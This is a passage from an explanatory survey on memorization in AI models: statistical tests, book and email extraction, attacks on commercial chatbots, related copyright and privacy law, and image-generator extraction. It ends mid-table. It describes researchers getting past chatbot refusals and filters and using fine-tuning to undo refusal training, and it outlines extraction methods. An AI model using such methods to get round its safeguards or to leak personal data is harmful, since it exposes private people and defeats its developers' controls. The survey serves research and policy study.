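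They describe this as an extreme case. They tried only a handful of settings, and the method gives the same output on every run, so luck in sampling can't explain the result. But it proves only that a whole book can be recovered from one model, and doesn't show how many other books could be.

Repetition probably explains much of the difference between books. The seven largest models, from four developers, had all memorized the same two regions of *Beloved*, both of which contain lines widely quoted online. Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, showed a similar pattern. It could complete text in only four places in a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, including passages that Coates quotes from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama. Nobody outside Meta can count how many copies of *Harry Potter* or its excerpts were in Llama's training data, so the books,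 unlike the Reddit links, can't be used to measure how many copies it takes for a model to memorize a text.

### Comparing with text the model never saw

The Phi 4 test was a control to check whether the method would report extraction from a book that the model had not trained on. Such controls are common but informal. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues turn them into a test with a stated error rate.

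The tester first collects N control texts that the model never saw and that resemble the candidate texts in source, format and length. Every text gets the same kind of prompt and the same score, usually the probability of the correct continuation. The p-value for a candidate is

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

If 4 of 5,000 controls score at least as high as the candidate, the p-value is 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. A tester who chose a false-positive rate of 0.1% in advance can then claim that the model memorized the candidate. This is a conformal test, which gets its error rate from ranks and needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. If the candidate were just another unseen text, it would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the ranking, so its chance of reaching the top five would be 5/5,001.

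The arithmetic is the same as in the rank test for canaries, but the guarantee is weaker because the tester has to find comparable controls. In the canary test, the data's owner draws the string at random, which makes all the candidates equally likely.

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The candidates were 5,000 Wikipedia passages from entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, and the controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. They generated continuations of two lengths, choosing the most likely token at each step, and compared them.

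| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the apparent extractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

The floor is the rate at which the procedure flags text that the model can't have memorized. Without controls, a tester would have attributed all 7.54% to memorization, although predictability alone could account for about a quarter of it. The test can't identify which reproduced passages make up that quarter. At 50 tokens, the floor comes from one control passage whose text turned out to have been in the training data, so the true share is probably below 5%.

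A 10-token test produces ten times as many matches as a 50-token test, but those matches are weaker evidence of memorization. Probabilities give a finer comparison. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a 10-token continuation needs a probability above 95% to count as memorized, while a 50-token continuation needs only about 0.0009%. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper and colleagues find that 1.06% of the training passages show memorization at 10 tokens and 2.64% at 50.

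This experiment splits members from non-members by date, as WikiMIA did to its ruin, though over a much shorter period. If entries from 2024 are harder to predict because they describe newer events, the threshold will be too low and the test will count too many passages as memorized. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that such a mismatch can push the real error rate above the stated one. The problem matters most for passages just over the threshold, and a slight difference in topic is a poor explanation for a model reproducing 50 tokens exactly.

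### Memorized but out of reach

To set thresholds for single books, Cooper and colleagues paired four titles from Books3 with newer books by the same authors, published after Llama 3.1's training data ended. For example, they paired *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They removed quotations from older works, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", from the newer books and used the highest remaining probability as the threshold for the older book.

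For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, at least 18 orders of magnitude below the 0.1% minimum in the earlier study. By this standard, the memorized share was 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, had one window above its threshold.

A probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens is about 38% per token, which is high for prose but not extraordinary. The threshold also comes from a single newer book, so it has no certified error rate. The two books in a pair also differ in more than their dates. The web has many summaries and discussions of *The Da Vinci Code*, which could make its text easier to predict even for a model that never trained on the novel, as in the thought experiment about Harry Potter's name. The weakest claims are therefore open to doubt. But when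 Cooper and colleagues raised each threshold 100,000-fold, the three figures fell to 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%, so most of the result doesn't depend on borderline passages.

Nobody could extract the borderline passages in practice. To have a 95% chance of generating a text with probability 10⁻²¹, someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues propose calling a text extractably memorized only if it passes the matched comparison and a stated procedure would produce it, with high probability, within a realistic number of queries. With a limit of 100,000 queries, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies if the match must be exact, and 18.7% if up to five edits are allowed.

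The 68.5% figure for this book is relevant to whether the weights contain a copy, which matters in copyright law. The 12.3% figure is closer to what an attacker could get, though the attacker would still need the text before each passage and a way to recognize the right answer among 100,000.

### Text reproduced without the original

Some researchers doubt that a model's reproducing a text is good evidence that the text was in its training data. In the retraining experiment described earlier, new models still completed many of the deleted sequences. Liu and colleagues conclude from this that a model can reproduce a text that was never in its training data, at least if being "in" the data means sharing an exact run of words with it.

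Cooper and colleagues reply that many of those sequences remained in the data as near-copies. Deleting one version of a text does not remove the others, and a model trained on a near-copy has trained on the content. They define a text as unseen only if the data contains nothing within a set number of edits of it.

Liu and colleagues' own results fit this reply, since nearly all the completions disappeared once they also removed partial matches. Their sequences were also short, with a 25-token prompt and a 25-token continuation. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the set-up with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and found that software licences and other boilerplate were especially common among the completed texts. Boilerplate comes in many slightly different versions, so deleting one exact wording removes very little of it.

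The objection therefore applies to claims about which document a developer used, and much less to the claim that the model stores the text. If the model outputs Maren Oduya's phone number to a stranger, it makes no difference to her which web page the number came from.

### From famous books to personal records

The most important difference between Oduya's line and *Harry Potter* seems to be that the line is on one page, while the book's text is widely copied. The book results show what a large model can store under favourable conditions, but they don't show that it stores a line it processed once. The GPT-2 results suggest that it usually doesn't, since the model did not reproduce the Reddit links that appeared 17 times or fewer, even after about 12 passes over the data.

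But some personal records appear many times in training data. GPT-2 reproduced the full contact details of a person who had posted them for a software project, and such details can spread with every copy of the software. An address in the footer of every page of a website is also repeated. Few people are exposed in this way, so a low average extraction rate would hide them, just as it hid the memorization of *1984*.

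Personal details are also much shorter than 50 tokens, and the 10-token result shows how misleading short matches can be. However, tests are easier to calibrate for random digits than for prose. A tester can compare Oduya's number with thousands of others in the same format, as Rossi and colleagues did with hashes, without having to argue that they are similar in style or topic. Email addresses are harder to test because a model can often guess them from a person's name and employer.

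The closest measurements of personal details use emails from the energy company Enron that became public after the company's collapse. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model for one extra pass on these emails, then prompted it with the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number. The model had at least a 50% chance of producing the exact address or number within 10,000 tries for 213 of 3,000 email addresses and 5 of 3,000 phone numbers.

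Even these low counts may include guesses. If a model had learned only the first six digits that a company's phone numbers share and picked the last four at random, it would have a 63% chance of producing the right number within 10,000 tries. When the required chance was raised to 99%, 139 addresses and 3 phone numbers remained. An attacker would also face up to 10,000 different answers with no indication of which is right. The model trained on the emails last, which makes them easier to recall than a page from the middle of pre-training.

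### Diffusion language models

The models discussed so far generate text from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order and often several at a time, so it can use the text on both sides of a blank.

Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model and an ordinary model of the same size on the same data, then ran the Enron test on both. The diffusion model reached the 50% level for no phone numbers and 16 email addresses, compared with 213 addresses for the ordinary model. Filling in more tokens per step reduced leakage further. LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, reached that level for 179 addresses when it filled in one token at a time but only 9 when it filled in all of them at once.

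This comparison used only the text before each address, which suits the ordinary model. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, let the attacker use the text on both sides. They fine-tuned LLaDA on 10,000 Enron messages for five passes and revealed 50 tokens of each 100-token snippet. The model recovered 1.95% of the email addresses when all 50 tokens were at the start of the snippet, and 6.33% when 25 were at each end.

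They also tested an attacker who has the training documents with the personal details blacked out, perhaps because a court ordered their release in that form. Given the whole snippet except the email address, LLaDA filled in 40.5% of the addresses correctly. Before fine-tuning it got only 1.4% right, so guessing explains few of the correct answers. For phone numbers, the rate rose from 0.3% to 28.9% with fine-tuning.

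Llama 2 7B, an autoregressive model fine-tuned in the same way, recovered 35.9% of the addresses from the preceding text alone. It recovered about 50% when Wang and Asokan sampled 16 candidates and used the text after the gap to choose among them. Diffusion models therefore look safer mainly when the attacker has only the text before the secret. If an organization fine-tunes either kind of model on its own letters and later publishes those letters with the names and numbers removed, attackers could use the published text as prompts to recover the missing details.

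## Extraction from commercial products and its use as evidence

The book and email measurements used models whose weights or token probabilities researchers could read. A customer of a commercial chatbot gets only text, and the company has usually tried to stop the system from reproducing its training data. Yet much of the litigation over memorization concerns these products.

### What a product hides

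Without token probabilities, a tester can't calculate how likely a passage is and has to make the system write it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain that the usual 50-token test also works poorly because a chatbot trained for conversation tends to respond to a fragment of text instead of continuing it. Customers also have little control over how the software picks tokens, so they can't use the beam search that recovered *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B.

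The main safeguards in commercial products are training the model to refuse some requests and, in some cases, adding a filter, a separate program that blocks certain outputs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, sometimes returns an empty response with a notice naming the book it was about to reproduce. A failed extraction can therefore mean that the model never memorized the text, that it refused the request, or that a filter blocked the output.

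The tester usually doesn't know what was in the training data and has to infer from the output that a text was included. A long, exact and unpredictable match is good evidence of that, and it avoids the unknown error rate that makes membership scores such weak evidence in court. However, *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) points out that a system connected to a search engine can fetch a page and copy from it without having memorized it. If a chatbot gives a stranger Maren Oduya's phone number, she would need to know whether the model memorized the number or looked it up, because removing her page from the training data would not stop a search tool from finding it.

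### ChatGPT in 2023

The best-known early attack on a product is by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They found an unusual kind of prompt that made ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, stop conversing and produce raw text, some of it memorized. The attack made the model emit training text at about 150 times its normal rate, and the team collected more than 10,000 distinct training passages for about $200. Because OpenAI had not published its training data, the team assembled about nine terabytes of public web text for comparison and counted an output only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched that text exactly.

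They also searched 15,000 of the outputs for names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details. Of these, 16.9% contained personal information that also appeared in their web collection. Among the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8% had details that appeared in the collection. The details in the rest may have been invented, or may have been real but from pages outside the collection.

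These percentages describe outputs produced under attack and don't measure the risk in an ordinary conversation. A match shows only that a detail exists somewhere on the web, not that the model connected it to the right person or that a phone number still worked. ChatGPT no longer runs on that model, but the study showed that a chatbot can memorize a lot of text without revealing it in normal use.

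### Books from four products

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether they could recover whole books in this way. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tested four commercial systems on eleven books under US copyright and two in the public domain. They supplied the opening words of a book, asked the system to continue, and kept asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers circumvented their safeguards.

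The researchers measured near-verbatim recall because exact matching would have been too strict for outputs that ran to many thousands of words and contained gaps and repetitions. Their software finds runs of words that appear in the same order in the book and the output. It joins runs separated by at most two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins runs separated by up to ten words and discards any with fewer than 100 matching words. Near-verbatim recall is the number of matching words left, divided by the length of the book.

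For example, two matching runs of 70 and 45 words with six altered words between them count as 115 words, while an isolated run of 90 words is not counted. The measure also ignores passages that come out in the wrong order, so it is more likely to understate extraction than overstate it.

These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* book.

| System | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
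|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other runs recovered 10% or less. Even a low percentage of a long book can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced came to about 3,700 words.

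The table is a poor basis for ranking the companies because the researchers used different settings for each system and mainly reported the run that recovered the most text. They also chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized, so the results can't show how much of a typical book could be extracted. GPT-4.1's score is low partly because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, and it may have memorized more than it produced.

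As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. Every system failed to complete its opening, so the researchers never ran the rest of the procedure on it. The control therefore doesn't measure how often the full procedure finds false matches. Coincidental matches are unlikely, however, because each match must be at least 100 words long, and coincidence can't plausibly explain a 9,000-word match. All the systems also failed on *The Duchess War*, a romance novel that has been in the Books3 collection since 2020, so the failure on the newer novel could be due to its obscurity as much as its date.

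Newer models have replaced all four. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface by the end of November 2025, but the procedure still worked on some of the systems when the researchers checked in December. Memorization varied a lot even between successive versions of Llama, and companies can change a filter without changing the model. These figures therefore can't be used to estimate what a current product would reveal.

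### The dispute over fine-tuned models

Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, which changes the weights and can undo the training to refuse. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose in an author's style. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 books outside the fine-tuning data. For 51 of these books, all by other writers, they had fine-tuned the models only on Haruki Murakami's novels. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, with single runs of more than 460 words.

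That percentage is the share of the book's words covered by all of a model's outputs combined. Each model wrote 100 versions of every passage. A word in the book counts as covered if it falls within a run of at least five words that appears in any of those outputs, even one written for a different passage. A model can therefore score 90% without any single output containing even a page of the book.

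Matches as short as five words can easily be coincidences. Almost any long novel contains "at the end of the", and a model that writes 100 times the length of a book has many chances to produce such phrases. In the November 2026 version of the paper, Liu and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing the models' outputs for one book with an unrelated book, and found average coverage of 11.1%. When they compared outputs with the correct book, average coverage was 35.2% for books by the author used in fine-tuning and 48.5% for books by others, so common phrases explain only part of the result.

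The summaries are another possible source of matches. If a summary says that a woman hands her ferry tickets to a customs officer, who tears them in two, a model could easily write "the officer tore the tickets in two". If the novel contains the same seven words, they count as a match. Liu and colleagues discard matches that repeat five or more consecutive words of the summary, but this one shares only "in two" with it. The comparison with unrelated books can't detect the problem, because the summary then describes a different story from the book being compared.

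They did check whether summaries that shared more with the original passage led to longer matches, and found almost no relationship. This is useful evidence about long matches, but it doesn't show how many short matches came from the summaries, because the check used only the longest match for each passage and a few very long ones can dominate such a correlation. A better control would run the whole procedure, including the summaries, on books published after the models' training data ended.

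The results for individual books show how little coverage alone can tell a reader.

| Book | Model | Coverage | Longest run in one output | Runs over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Normal People* | GPT-4o, unchanged | 6.7% | 13 words | 0 |
| *Normal People* | DeepSeek-V3.1, fine-tuned | 38.9% | 18 words | 0 |
| *Normal People* | GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 40.4% | 38 words | 7 |
| *Never Let Me Go* | GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 60.8% | 225 words | 117 |

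The two fine-tuned models have nearly the same coverage of *Normal People*, but one never produced more than 18 consecutive words of the requested passage, which is weak evidence of memorization. The 225-word run from *Never Let Me Go* is very strong evidence, because a model working from a summary could not arrive at that exact wording by chance.

The central claim, that fine-tuning can bring out books a model memorized earlier, therefore holds despite these objections, at least for books with long runs. About 40% of GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one in the summary, so the summary is unlikely to have supplied them. Tests on Llama 3.1 405B also support the claim. The base model had 92.0% coverage, with runs of up to 2,680 words. Training to follow instructions reduced coverage to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning then raised it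 to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

Lemley and Cooper, a law professor and a computer scientist who also worked on the book studies, cite the paper in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) as showing that such memorization exists. They add that a fine-tuned model no longer has the same weights as the one the public uses.

Liu and colleagues' experiment gives little support for their further suggestion that the output could substitute for buying the book. Someone needs the book to write the summaries, and again to pick out the genuine fragments and put them in order. Across three models and 81 books, the procedure generated about 24,300 books' worth of text. The *Harry Potter* runs are better evidence for substitution, since they required only the opening words and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced three quarters of the book for less than the price of a paperback.

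The paper also argues that developers trained on complete pirated books. Eighty of the 81 titles are in at least one of two pirated collections, and most of the longest extracted runs do not appear word for word in two large collections of web text. But when Liu and colleagues ignored differences in case and punctuation, they found about 87% of the runs longer than 150 words in those web collections. Neither web collection covers the whole web, so the remaining 13% are consistent with developers using pirated copies but don't prove it.

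### How often users see copied text

A determined tester can get very different output from a model than ordinary users do. Both kinds of measurement have come up in the lawsuit that the *New York Times* and other news organizations brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Rijo's account of the September 2026 filings, OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 instances of verbatim copying, a rate of 0.00012%. The *Times*'s expert found a rate of 0.00011%. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words.

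The publishers' experts also ran more than 250 million prompts designed to draw out articles, some of them on versions of the models that the public can't use. They recovered text from fewer than 2.6% of the works in the case, and an average of less than 4.4% of the text of each of those works.

The two sides may disagree more about which of these numbers matters than about the numbers themselves. The logs measure how often copying occurs in everyday use, where most conversations have nothing to do with news articles, so a low rate there is no evidence that the weights contain few articles. One instance in about 830,000 conversations is rare, but it would still amount to about 1,200 instances in a billion. The designed prompts come closer to measuring what the models have stored, though they too can miss memorized text. The results of 250 million hostile prompts are not evidence that readers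 use ChatGPT to avoid paying for a newspaper.

### When a model contains a copy

The main US rulings so far concern the copying developers do to train models. In June 2025, federal judges in California held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training language models on books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Ahmed and colleagues note that the plaintiffs in both cases did not show that the model could output substantial parts of their books. A federal court in Delaware ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had copied legal summaries to build a competitor to the research service Westlaw. The Rio Times (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that an appeals court upheld that ruling in September 2026 but distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI.

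Evidence of extraction could matter in later cases. Liu and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, compare such cases with the lawsuits over Google's scanning of library books. The courts accepted that Google could keep full copies partly because its security was good and the authors' fears of a leak were hypothetical. If users can get books out of a language model with little effort, a court might judge its developer less favorably. The strength of this argument depends on how much effort extraction takes, so the dispute over coverage figures also matters in law.

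If a model is itself a copy of protected work, making or distributing it can infringe copyright even if nobody extracts anything. In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite conclusions on whether a model was an infringing copy. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, brought by a German music rights society, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorized in the model were infringing copies, as were the lyrics in ChatGPT's outputs. That decision is under appeal. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The cases involved different kinds of model and different evidence, so the rulings don't directly contradict each other on the facts.

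No US court has decided whether a model contains a copy of a work it has memorized. US law defines a copy as an object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it. Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will ask how easily the work can be extracted. They think a court would probably find a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book in Llama 3.1 70B, which reproduces it on every run with the right software. They think the model contains no copy of *Sandman Slim* in any meaningful legal sense, because no prompt they tried extracted its text.

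The difficult cases are works that appear once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper think these are probably not copies. A model that writes the original passage once in 1,000 tries writes something else the other 999 times, and nobody would say that it stores those other texts. They compare the model to Microsoft Word, which can be used to write any book but doesn't contain every book. The main reason for doubt, which they also give, is that the memorized passage may have a probability of 0.1% while each of the alternatives has a probability of one in 100 million, so the model clearly holds something about that passage that it doesn't hold about the others.

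Another difficulty with their test is that the same weights might contain a copy when run with one program but not with another. Beam search, for example, can return a passage on every run even if its probability is only 0.1%, as long as no other continuation is more likely. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer can also change as extraction methods improve, which means that a developer can't be sure of a model's legal status when releasing it.

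If a court found that the weights contain copies, open-weight models would be affected most, since each download would make another copy. The court could in principle order the developer to destroy the model. It could also excuse the copying as fair use, or treat it as trivial if a product's safeguards make the text very hard to extract. Lemley has represented the defendants in both *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, which may have influenced the argument, although its conclusion about *Harry Potter* does not favour Meta.

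### When a model counts as anonymous

A similar question arises for personal data under European data protection law, which applies a stricter test. The law doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a developer whose model is anonymous has fewer duties once training is over. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models don't store personal data, because they contain only numerical relationships between tokens.

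The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view in *Opinion 28/2024*, published that December. The Board says authorities can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must examine each case. For a model to qualify as anonymous, the likelihood must be insignificant both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and that a user could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

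The Board expects developers to document how well a model resists known attacks, including membership inference and training data extraction. Successfully extracting private details is strong evidence that a model is not anonymous, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it is.

Copyright law and data protection law could treat the same model differently. If a model produced Oduya's number once in 1,000 attempts, Lemley and Cooper's reasoning suggests that it would not contain a copy under copyright law. A data protection authority might still find the risk more than insignificant, especially if a caller could check the number by dialling it. Any wrong numbers among the other 999 answers would, though, make the risk smaller than the probability alone suggests.

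### Real and invented contact details

It can be hard to tell whether a model recovered a detail from its training data or guessed it, as the few well-documented incidents show. In *How Strangers Got My Email Address From ChatGPT's Model* (December 2023), the journalist Jeremy White described how a researcher at Indiana University obtained email addresses for more than 30 *New York Times* employees from GPT-3.5 Turbo after fine-tuning weakened its safeguards. About 80% of the work addresses were correct, but some of the personal addresses were off by a few characters or entirely wrong.

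Despite their accuracy, the work addresses are weaker evidence of memorization than the personal ones, since a model can often guess a work address from the employee's name. A correct personal address with an unusual spelling would be much harder to guess. A correct guess still does the same harm as a memorized address to the person who receives the unwanted email.

A wrong answer can also expose a real person's information. In June 2025, the *Guardian* reported that Meta's WhatsApp assistant had given a man a stranger's private mobile number when he asked for a train company's helpline. Meta said that the number was on the stranger's website and had the same first five digits as the real helpline. The assistant could have memorized the number from the website, or it could have made up the remaining digits and produced a working number by chance. The output alone doesn't show which happened,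 and outsiders can't see the model's probabilities, which might.

Models also mix real and false details. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, after ChatGPT said he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons. ChatGPT invented the crime but correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. A test that looks only for exact matches with training data would find at most a few true facts about him and miss the false accusation that harmed him.

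## Experiments on image generators and vision-language models

Researchers have also run membership inference and data extraction attacks on models that work with images. Most of the image generators they tested are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to a captioned image, and the model learns to predict that noise. To generate a new image, the software starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts the noise the model predicts, with the user's caption guiding the result. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight generator, learned this way from 160 million images.

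A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in text. LLaVA, an open model that appears in many of the tests, has three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small network (the projector) converts these into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. Developers train the parts in separate stages, so a picture can be in the data for one stage but not the others.

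### Near-copies from a caption

A generated picture hardly ever matches a training picture pixel for pixel, so exact matching doesn't work. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used a distance instead:

distance(a, b) = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are matching pixel values in the two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values. A picture saved as a medium-quality JPEG is at a distance of about 0.02 from the original. Nasr and colleagues counted a training picture as extracted if a generated one was within a distance of 0.15 from it.

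"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in all. Each generation starts from different noise, so two images from the same caption normally look different. If at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, the attack flagged them as a memorized image. To compare two images, it divided each into 16 tiles and used the distance between the corresponding tiles that differed most, which kept plain grey backgrounds from making unrelated images look alike. The researchers then compared the flagged images with the training data.

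| Model | Prompts | Training pictures recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated captions | 94 by distance, 109 after inspection by eye |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 most unusual pictures | 0 |
| Imagen (Google, unreleased) | 1,000 most duplicated captions | 23 |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual pictures | 3 |
| 16 small models trained on CIFAR-10 | None (about 1 million generated pictures) | 1,280 |

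The total of 109 is slightly uncertain, because the paper also states that inspection added 13 pictures, which would make 107. The abstract's figure of "over a thousand" extracted examples depends on the small models that the researchers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard research set of tiny pictures, so it isn't a count for Stable Diffusion.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that Imagen memorized more than Stable Diffusion. The rates for duplicated captions, 2.3% for Imagen and 0.03% for Stable Diffusion, weakly support this because the Imagen test covered only the 1,000 most duplicated captions, where memorization is most likely. In a better comparison, using unusual pictures, Imagen reproduced three that each appeared only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none from a list 20 times as long.

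Most of the pictures extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-copies in the training data. Repetition seems to matter a great deal for memorization, as it did with the Reddit links that GPT-2 memorized, though a search that starts from duplicated captions can't find many pictures that weren't repeated. The contents of the extracted pictures are more worrying for privacy than their number, because the main subject in 58% of them was a recognizable person. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", for example, produced a near-copy of the author's Wikipedia portrait.

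The distance rule also leaves out some harms. For example, Stable Diffusion can produce a new, recognizable picture of Barack Obama, but this doesn't count as extraction because the picture is not close to any training picture.

### Templates in later tests

An attacker in the 2023 study had to know captions from the training data. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni tried ordinary product descriptions as prompts instead (*Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, 2025). Online shops often paste different designs onto one stock photograph, so the training data contains many pictures that are identical except for the pattern on a shirt or rug. A model can memorize the shared part, which researchers call a template.

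The researchers collected 108 product phrases from shopping sites and combined them with words such as "floral" and "blue". They generated about 11,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, used software to mask the part that varies, such as the front of a shirt, and looked for matches in what remained. They also searched by eye. They found 67 templates, which came from 43 of the phrases. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person who had modelled for a shop. The prompt did not include that person's name, so a user could expose a stranger by accident.

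Yarkoni and colleagues list their 67 copied pictures alongside the 109, 170 and 153 reported in three earlier studies. These counts aren't directly comparable, because the studies variously counted near-copies of whole pictures, copied objects and templates.

Removing duplicates from the training data reduces copying of whole pictures more than copying of templates. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), citing a 2023 study, reports that exact copying is much rarer in newer models trained on deduplicated data. It therefore examines only templates for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and even then many prompts known to trigger memorization no longer produced close matches. Templates are harder to remove because duplicate-detection software compares whole pictures. Yarkoni and colleagues found that it had missed many variants of the same stock photograph.

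### Membership tests on image generators

A tester can read a language model's loss on a text directly, but a diffusion model's loss depends on how much noise the tester first adds to the image. The model can restore almost any image with very little noise and none with too much. Nasr and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 models at different noise levels using LiRA, an attack that compares a model with reference models. The attack worked best at noise levels between steps 50 and 300 of 1,000. At step 100, it identified 71% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The members were a random half of the dataset, so the comparison with non-members was fair.

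Duplicates made pictures easier to extract from Stable Diffusion but harder for LiRA to classify as members or non-members of the training set. The CIFAR-10 pictures that were hardest to classify all had an identical copy in the dataset. As with the syndicated news articles, a model trained on the copy behaves as if it had trained on the picture itself.

Attacks that scored well on small models again did worse on large pre-trained ones. In *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, Liang and You (2024) retested published attacks on pre-trained diffusion models, using members and non-members without the usual bias. The attacks performed significantly worse, and Liang and You concluded that they are not reliable evidence of unauthorized training.

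A newer type of image generator turns a picture into tokens and predicts them, much as a language model predicts words. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven such models trained on ImageNet, a research collection far smaller than the data behind commercial generators. The tests used 10,000 training pictures as members and 10,000 pictures from ImageNet's validation set as non-members.

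Attacks designed for text transferred poorly. On the smallest models they performed close to random guessing, and the best identified 16.68% of the largest model's training images at a 1% false-positive rate. Kowalczuk and colleagues compared the model's predictions with and without the image's category label, which raised the best result to 94.57%. Comparable attacks on diffusion models reached 6.38%.

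They also extracted 698 training pictures from one model, 36 from another and 5 from a third, using only 5,000 generations. They gave the models the first part of each tokenized picture, as in the 50-token test for text, whereas the attack on Stable Diffusion used only captions. Some of the apparent difference between the two kinds of generator therefore comes from giving the attacker part of the picture. The membership results don't have this problem and suggest that token-predicting generators do leak more, at least when trained on a modest dataset.

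### Confidence scores for pictures

Membership inference on text can score a model's predictions against the actual next tokens. An image given to a vision-language model provides no such tokens, because the encoder converts it into numerical vectors, and an outsider rarely knows the caption that accompanied it in training. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu et al., 2024) therefore measured the model's confidence in its predictions, whichever token it predicted.

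Their attack first asks the model to describe the picture. It then feeds in the picture, the instruction and the new description together, and reads the probabilities of all possible next tokens at each position. From these it computes the Rényi entropy, which is low when the model is confident:

H = log(Σ pⱼ^α) / (1 − α)

The pⱼ are the probabilities, and the attacker chooses α. With α at 0.5, three options with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% have an entropy of 0.67, while three equally likely options have an entropy of 1.10. The attack, MaxRényi-K%, averages the highest K% of these entropies, and a low average suggests that the picture was in the training data.

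Li and colleagues report AUCs of up to 0.743 on LLaVA and 0.795 on MiniGPT-4, another open model, for one set of photographs, and 0.815 on OpenAI's GPT-4. A related score reached 0.993 on text from LLaVA's last training stage, but the non-members in that test were new answers that GPT-4 wrote to the same questions, so the score may partly reflect a difference in style.

The pictures had a similar problem. In the first of two test sets, the members came from COCO, a collection of Flickr photographs from before 2014, and the non-members were Flickr photographs uploaded from January 2024. In the second, the members came from the web and the non-members were pictures the image generator DALL-E 2 made from the members' captions.

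In *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a blind classifier on half of each set (300 pictures) and tested it on the other half. They also built sets made up entirely of members or entirely of non-members, on which a genuine membership test should have an AUC of 0.5. The table gives AUCs, with the better of two MaxRényi-K% variants for LLaVA-1.5.

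| Groups compared | Blind classifier | MaxRényi-K% |
|---|---|---|
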